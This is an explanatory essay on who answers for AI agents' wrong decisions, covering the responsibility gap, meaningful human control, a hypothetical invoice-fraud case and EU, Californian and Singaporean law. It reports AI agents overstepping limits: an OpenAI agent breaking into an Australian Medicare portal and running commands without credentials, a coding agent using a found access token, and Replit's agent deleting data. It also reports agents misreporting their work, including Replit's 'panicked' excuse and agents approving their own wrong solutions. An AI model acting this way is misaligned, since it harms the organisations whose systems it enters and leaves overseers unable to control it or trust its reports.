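An agent can hold the first kind of responsibility without the other three. The firm assigned it the job of paying invoices, so the payment can reasonably be called the agent's task. But as Luciana Rousseau of the Morson Group argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a system can occupy a role without owning the consequences. The agent has no money, career or reputation to lose, and if the firm switches it off as a punishment, the firm bears the loss.

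The agent can explain its decision, but the explanation may be worth little, as when the Replit agent claimed to have "panicked". Blaming the agent is also difficult, since blame normally requires somebody who understood that an act was wrong and could have held back for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever meet this standard. Making the agent liable wouldn't work either, because it owns nothing from which a court could collect $4,560.

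### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when the agent isn't to blame for a wrong decision, sometimes no person is either.

He begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility lies with whoever controls them. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do and passes control to the user through the operating manual. An operator who then uses the device as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion.

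Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The building's owner didn't tell the lift to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to the people using it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

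1. A person is justly to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it has learned, which its maker and operator can't fully inspect or predict.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator had enough knowledge and control.
4. Nobody else did either.

So nobody can justly be blamed for those actions, a problem Matthias calls the responsibility gap. He doesn't think society will give up learning machines to avoid it, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

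The argument only partly fits today's agents. The lift keeps learning while it operates, whereas the language model behind an invoice agent usually stays the same until the developer updates it. But the documents the agent reads and the notes it saves also affect what it does, and nobody can predict how it will respond to every unfamiliar bill by inspecting the model.

Matthias also considers having an expert check every decision and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for his example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, because the machine is meant for places where no expert is available. Most accounts departments do have an expert. A clerk could have telephoned the supplier on a number the firm already had and asked whether its bank account had changed.

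### Closing the gap

Several philosophers reject the conclusion. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because people are often to blame for outcomes they couldn't predict in detail. A shopkeeper can be blamed for leaving the door unlocked overnight, even without knowing who, if anyone, will rob the shop. The finance manager couldn't have known that this particular bill was false, but she could have known that criminals send false bills and that her agent could change a supplier's bank details without asking anyone.

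Matthias anticipates something like this reply in a footnote, where he says that statistics about a machine's reliability don't help to assign responsibility because they don't guarantee that it will avoid an error. That is true, but carelessness doesn't depend on a guarantee. If the firm knows roughly how often its agent makes a wrong payment, somebody can be to blame for doing nothing about it. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

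Another reply is that someone can fill the responsibility gap by agreeing to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), propose that a person of sufficiently high rank accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, even if that person did nothing to cause the particular act. Similarly, the firm's finance director could sign a statement that she will answer for every payment the invoice agent makes.

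Her signature would settle who has to explain the fraud and whose budget covers it. She would be accountable, but not to blame if she had taken every reasonable precaution. Holding her accountable could also be unfair if the company had pressed her to sign but given her no say in how the agent works.

In some cases, there will still be nobody to blame. A careful firm could test its agent, limit its permissions and still suffer a loss that nobody foresaw. Matthias describes a comparable case without a learning machine, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost through means such as taxes and insurance.

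This seems less alarming than the gap Matthias describes, which he says threatens the foundations of law and morality. One reason is that he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so when no one is to blame, it looks as if no one is responsible at all. But the packaging supplier mainly needs to know who will pay it. The firm can owe the supplier an explanation and $4,560 even if everyone in the office behaved sensibly.

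### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what people must arrange beforehand so that a system remains under their control, rather than who to blame afterwards. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people wanted human control to mean more than a soldier pressing a button.

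They set two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The firm's reason for paying the bill is that it owes money to the packaging supplier. An agent that tracks this reason would stop if a change of bank account had not been confirmed. The agent in the example checks only whether the amount is right, so it pays even if the new account belongs to a thief.

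The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who properly understands it. This person has to know what the system can do and what effects it might have. They also have to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires somebody to approve each payment. An agent could run unattended and still satisfy both if it stops at every unconfirmed bank account and its manager knows its limits and accepts that she will answer for it. A clerk who approves every payment but understands nothing about the agent doesn't satisfy the tracing condition.

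Tracking is harder to establish than tracing. The manager can test whether the agent stops at a changed account, but she can't test its response to every reason the firm might have, such as a promise she made by phone. Under the theory, the firm must also decide whose reasons count when the manager wants to pay late and the supplier needs the money. The two conditions help identify what is missing from a set-up, but they don't define how much control is enough.

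### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can blame the person nearest to an automated system for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

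One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious mistakes and lost control. Elish argues that focusing on pilot error obscures the role of automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

The approval clerk is in a similar position. Donna Wilczek of Basware, a company that sells invoice-processing software, told ITPro that employees who face a long queue with little explanation will "just click through". They then take the blame for a decision the system had in effect already made.

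The person nearest to a mistake is not always a scapegoat. If the clerk saw a clear warning about the new bank account and had time to ring the supplier but didn't bother, the clerk is partly to blame. Wilczek's own test is whether the employee was really able to make the decision.

### What each party could have known and prevented

Knowledge and control, which Matthias thought were missing, can help compare the parties in the fraud. The deployer is the firm as a whole, and the finance manager is the person inside it who decided what the agent could do.

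| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the agent believed false messages in tests, but nothing about this supplier | Warned customers, and blocked changes to bank details by default |
| Deployer | That payment fraud is common and that the agent would handle its money | Paid for separate checks, or kept the agent away from payments |
| Finance manager | Which records the agent could change and which payments nobody would see | Refused it permission to change bank details |
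| Reviewing clerk | What the screen showed, in the time available | Refused this one payment |

By this comparison, the finance manager is the most answerable, because she knew the most about the agent's permissions and could have prevented the fraud by changing one of them. Wilczek reaches the same conclusion from the general rule that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake".

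A software company has an interest in a rule that makes its customers accountable. Jerry Caviston, who runs another software company, Archive360, likewise told ITPro that a firm can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. But he accepted that a provider may share responsibility for a defect. If the developer had advertised that its agent confirms new bank accounts, but the agent didn't, the manager would have made a reasonable decision based on false information, and much of the blame would move to the developer.

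More parties also make it harder to establish what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make responsibility harder to assign. The developer has records of how it trained the model, the firm has the supplier's emails, and each may be reluctant to share what it has with the other.

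### The same fraud in three set-ups

**The clerk approves each payment.** The screen shows the supplier's name, the correct amount and a delivery record that supports it, but not that the agent changed the bank account an hour earlier, so the clerk approves the payment. The firm had assigned the clerk the check, and the log records the clerk's name, but the clerk had no way to know about the fraud. Blaming the clerk would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Whoever designed the screen and left out the account change is more responsible.

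If the screen had shown the change and the firm's policy had been to ring the supplier, the clerk would bear some of the blame. How much would depend on the workload, because a clerk with 400 payments to approve that day can't ring many suppliers.

**The clerk monitors.** Payments go to the bank every hour unless the clerk removes them from the queue. The clerk could have stopped this one only by noticing it among the others in time, so it matters what the firm told the clerk to look for and whether it gave them other work at the same time. The clerk may also be the first to suspect the fraud afterwards, and waiting until Monday to tell the bank would be the clerk's own mistake, whatever the agent had done.

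**If nobody watches the agent**, the payment leaves and the firm finds out when the real supplier complains. Although no person handled the payment, someone decided that an agent could change bank details and send money with no other check, and this kind of fraud was easy to foresee. That decision is easier to see here than in the other two set-ups because there is no clerk to blame, so a responsibility gap is less likely than it may seem.

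The answer would change if the manager had forbidden the agent to alter bank details but the agent had found another login that let it alter them anyway, as the coding agent at PocketOS found an access token. The manager would then have taken a sensible precaution, and the firm would need to find out who left the login where the agent could find it and whether the developer knew that its agent might use it.

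The firm is accountable to the supplier in all three set-ups. Removing the clerk changes who inside the firm may be to blame, but the supplier never agreed to the firm's experiment with automation and shouldn't have to care which set-up the firm chose.

### A named owner

The usual advice is to decide in advance who inside the firm will answer for an AI agent's wrong decisions. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that if nobody's name is on an AI workflow, "it shouldn't be running". The named owner needs the authority to change or suspend the workflow.

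An agent's named owner needs the authority to stop it, or they will be blamed for decisions they couldn't prevent. Suppose the finance manager is the named owner, but only the IT department can switch the agent off, and IT takes two days to answer requests. After the first fraudulent payment, she couldn't stop the agent from making more until IT responded. ITPro recommends that firms test how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority. They should also write down its permitted actions, decide when it must refer a case to a person, and keep records of its decisions.

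The records let the owner explain a payment without relying on the agent's own explanation. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire lists what a firm should be able to reconstruct: who or what started the work, the evidence it relied on, the tools it used, what it changed and which checks it passed. In the fraud case, these records would show that the new bank details came from one email and that nobody had confirmed them.

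The owner also needs to hear about problems. Wilczek suggests watching for signs such as a rise in supplier queries, since an agent can complete all its tasks and still cause trouble elsewhere. The packaging supplier's complaint is useful only if the person who answers the phone knows to pass it to the owner.

Many workers apparently wouldn't know who is answerable for an AI agent's wrong decision. Asana, which sells work management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK in 2025. According to ITPro, a third said they had no idea whom to contact when an AI-related problem arose.

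ITPro also cites the Wharton business school's 2025 report on AI adoption, which found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. This measures something different from the Asana figure. A finance manager may answer for a firm's invoice agent even if the firm has no chief AI officer, and appointing one doesn't ensure that clerks know who is answerable. The Asana figure is more worrying for stopping fraud.

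### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent, so no customer or reviewing clerk could share the blame. The case shows that accountability can go wrong even when nobody disputes whose agent it was.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, the agent was researching medical spending for an internal task and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and had read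 parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
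| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI could say it didn't know what its agent had done. This resembles the situation Matthias described, in which an agent acts where its maker can't see it. But OpenAI had chosen to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with a way to reach outside websites. It found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, later said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On this view, a developer has a duty to find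 out what its agents might do.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff had already recorded the breach and could have told the agency at any time. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that it should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. Services Australia took the portal offline within a week of the email, so it could have closed the weakness sooner if OpenAI had warned it earlier. The clearest blame in the case is therefore for a decision people made, not for anything the agent did.

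An organisation can't demand an explanation for something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency first rated the incident as low impact, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but also wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

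OpenAI apologised to Australians in late September, when SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that it would send an executive to the inquiry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon came instead and apologised again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He promised that the company would notify affected organisations immediately in future and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

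By then OpenAI had explained itself, apologised and accepted some costs, but it had not been penalised. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's account, says the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI had notified Services Australia voluntarily. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require them to do so.

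## What the law asks of those who build and use agents

Laws that already apply to AI agents differ on whether a person must check an agent's decision, and on who pays if nobody checked it and it was wrong.

The answers depend heavily on what the agent decides. The invoice agent moves money between businesses, but suppose a lender in the EU uses a similar agent to assess consumer loan applications. The agent misreads a woman's monthly income of €2,900 as €1,900 and refuses her a €6,000 loan. EU law gives her far more protection than it gives the carton supplier.

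| Law, judgment or guidance | Is it binding? | Must a person check? | Who pays for a wrong decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the postponed duties apply | People must be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system, but need not approve each decision | The Act provides for fines, not compensation |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | Yes, for automated decisions that seriously affect someone, but sometimes only if that person asks | The organisation that controls the data |
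| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, through national laws | Yes, if the borrower asks | The lender, if it wrongly grants a loan |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national laws | No | Usually the manufacturer, for certain kinds of harm |
| California's AB 316 | Yes | No | Whoever is liable under other laws |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Only on the two parties | No | The airline |
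| Singapore's guidance on agents | No | At checkpoints the firm sets | Other laws decide |

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a consumer's credit but not paying suppliers. A firm can therefore run the invoice agent without meeting the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, however much money the agent handles.

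Developers, which the Act calls providers, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's online *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a loan agent that refuses applicants on its own should need stronger oversight than one that only advises.

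None of this requires a loan officer to approve each refusal. An officer on the loop could satisfy Article 14 if they can, in practice, spot and reverse wrong refusals. Legislators did require approval in one case, identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

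Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. The developer must enable the people overseeing the system to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much. This is a modest requirement, because an officer can know about automation bias and still approve the two-hundredth refusal of the day without opening the payslip. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, although a regulator could argue that an officer who misses most errors isn't overseeing the system effectively.

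The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's own duties. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

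The developer designs the screen, and the lender decides how many cases an officer must review in an hour. Either choice can lead officers to approve decisions without properly checking them. The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires could include enough time to read each case, but the article does not set a maximum workload.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

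Some loan agents may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a private lender puts one into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only if the agent's design changes significantly on or after that date. Developers often replace the language models behind agents, so lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether a new model is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

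Once the duties apply, a large company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to public funds. The woman who was refused a loan would have to claim compensation under another law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

### Decisions made solely by machine

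The GDPR already applies to her case, and the AI Act leaves it largely intact, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in a marked-up copy of the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and that has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

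The invoice agent will rarely meet these conditions, because most suppliers are companies and Article 22 protects individuals. A freelance designer who bills the firm is an individual. Underpaying her by $240 probably wouldn't affect her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but removing her from the list of approved suppliers might.

A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer confirm each refusal. Whether that works depends on what the officer does. The main judgment on a similar question is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

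A lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

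The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases, and the Court's conclusion that the score was a decision rests on this finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank treated the score as one consideration among many, producing the score might not count as a decision.

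The Court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's final refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank couldn't because it didn't have the information.

SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside company, so it doesn't directly settle the case of an officer who confirms refusals proposed by the lender's own agent. But its reasoning applies fairly well to that case. If officers confirm almost all the refusals an agent proposes, it is hard to see why their click should make the decision a human one. The EU's data protection authorities take this view in their non-binding guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

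A lender that wants to show its officers really make the decisions would need better evidence than how often they agree with the agent, such as records of which documents they opened and how many planted errors they caught.

The judgment matters to developers too. A company that scores applicants for banks could itself be making the decisions if it controls how the personal data are used. It would then have to meet the conditions of Article 22 and couldn't simply refer applicants to the bank.

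### A person on request

The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A firm may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising such decisions must provide for the same rights. The law may therefore allow an agent to refuse a loan before anyone looks at the application, as long as a person looks at it if the applicant objects.

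This check depends on the applicant to object. The woman with the misread income may assume she earns too little and give up, and then nobody finds the error. A lender that learns about wrong refusals only from complaints will also underestimate how many its agent makes.

As well as asking for a new decision, applicants are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The Court of Justice held this in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and said that a complicated formula isn't enough. A lender would therefore struggle to comply if it had only its agent's own account of why the application was refused.

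The revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a similar right whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if a person also took part, so it doesn't depend on whether the officer really decided. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. EU countries must apply the new rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

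The directive also covers loans that an agent approves by mistake, and it puts the risk on the lender. If the agent reads €2,900 as €3,900 and grants a loan that the lender would otherwise have refused, the lender can't later cancel the agreement or change it to the borrower's disadvantage on the grounds that it assessed the borrower incorrectly. Lawplayer's copy of the directive makes one exception, for borrowers who knowingly withheld or falsified information.

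A firm that breaches Article 22 may have to compensate the person affected unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. It also risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change. National governments seemed reluctant, and a draft from their discussions in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations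 with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

### Blaming the AI

No law described so far requires a person to check the invoice agent's payments. The firm may still have to pay for the agent's mistakes, because its contract with the carton supplier doesn't depend on who or what handled the bill. If all 400 cartons arrived and the agent paid for 380, the firm owes another $240. If the agent sent $4,560 to a fraudster, the firm will usually still owe the real supplier, although a court might shift some of the loss to the supplier if its carelessness let the fraudster into its email.

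In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for information its chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But another page of the website ruled out the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

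Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

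The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. An agent that issued the refund itself would raise further questions, such as whether the airline could take the money back. But the court's reasoning doesn't depend on the chatbot being simple, and a company that gives its software more power has a weaker case for denying responsibility for the results.

California has put a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the legal version of the responsibility gap. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove the case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was also at fault.

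AB 316 stops both the firm and the developer from blaming the agent, but it doesn't divide the loss between them. If the invoice agent underpaid a Californian supplier, the firm couldn't defend itself by saying the agent had chosen the amount. If a fraudster deceived the agent, the firm and the developer could still argue over which of them should have prevented it.

American courts have begun to consider when a developer is legally responsible for decisions its customers delegate to software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the job of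 rejecting candidates. She did not find that Workday had discriminated. If courts accept the theory, the developer of an AI loan agent could face similar claims alongside the lender.

### When the agent is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to.

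The directive would help neither the carton supplier nor the refused borrower. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, such as family photographs that an agent deleted. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone, or damage to property or data used only for professional purposes, so a business that lost its customer records in an accident like Replit's couldn't claim.

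If the directive applies, the developer can't reduce what it owes the family by showing that somebody else should have checked the agent's work, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that party afterwards. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original developer's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer itself.

Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though EU countries can limit this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer that never tested whether its agent deletes files by mistake couldn't rely on its own ignorance.

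### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has issued guidance specifically for agents, but it is voluntary. IMDA's framework advises firms to limit what an agent can do, decide when a person must approve its actions, and test whether that oversight works. Ignoring this advice is not in itself illegal, but a firm that does so remains legally responsible under existing contract, negligence and data protection law for what its agents do.

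The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, published a white paper with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. It proposes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking a running agent's actions before it takes them. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, such as by initiating payments or approving credit, not for systems that only make recommendations.

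SAFR addresses the problem that agents can act faster than people can intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*. A bank would define an agent's mandate and limits beforehand. According to Charltons Quantum, checkpoints would verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and the bank could send some actions to a person for review.

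If a bank's invoice agent had a $4,000 limit, a checkpoint would stop a $4,560 payment and send it to a clerk. The record would show the proposed payment, the limit and the clerk's decision. The limit alone wouldn't catch a payment under $4,000 for cartons that never arrived.

SAFR is not a legal standard for banks, although their regulator, MAS, helped write it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't anticipate future rules. MAS has separately proposed guidelines on managing AI risk.

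Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He accepts that a checkpoint may be needed for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

### What a self-check is worth in court

A self-check is most useful to a firm when its liability depends on whether it took reasonable care. Air Canada lost partly because it hadn't shown such care. If it had regularly compared the chatbot's answers with its fare rules and corrected the errors, it would have had a better argument, though the tribunal might still have ruled against it. A firm accused of negligence over an agent could likewise point to its self-checks, its tests and the limits it set on the agent.

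The log alone would be weak evidence, because an entry reading "amount verified" shows only that the agent produced those words. In one experiment, coding agents approved nearly four in ten of their own wrong solutions. A court would probably give more weight to evidence that the firm had measured how many errors the self-check catches and added an independent check for the rest. This is a prediction, since the few judgments so far haven't ruled on an agent's self-check.

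Such records can also be used against the firm. If the agent flagged the new bank account as suspicious and then paid anyway, the log shows that the firm's system detected the danger. A test report showing that the self-check misses 40% of errors makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an error. Firms shouldn't respond by testing less, because failing to test can itself be careless.

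The firm owes the supplier the missing $240 whether its agent checked the payment ten times or not at all, because an ordinary debt doesn't depend on how careful the debtor was. Under the Product Liability Directive, even a careful developer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, although a good self-check may make the product less likely to be defective.

For the loan agent, EU law treats reducing errors and providing human intervention as separate duties. In SCHUFA, the Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must both require measures to minimise the risk of errors and give the applicant a right to human intervention. A check by the agent itself or by another AI model could count towards the first duty. However accurate it is, it can't satisfy the second, or the AI Act's requirement for oversight by "natural persons".

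The person also has to check the decision independently of the agent. Suppose a refused applicant asks for a review, and the loan officer runs the agent again. It reuses the income figure it saved the first time, checks its calculation and confirms the refusal. The applicant has received a second automated decision, even though the officer started the process. To give her the review she asked for, the officer has to open her payslip, see that she earns €2,900, and have the authority to reverse the refusal.
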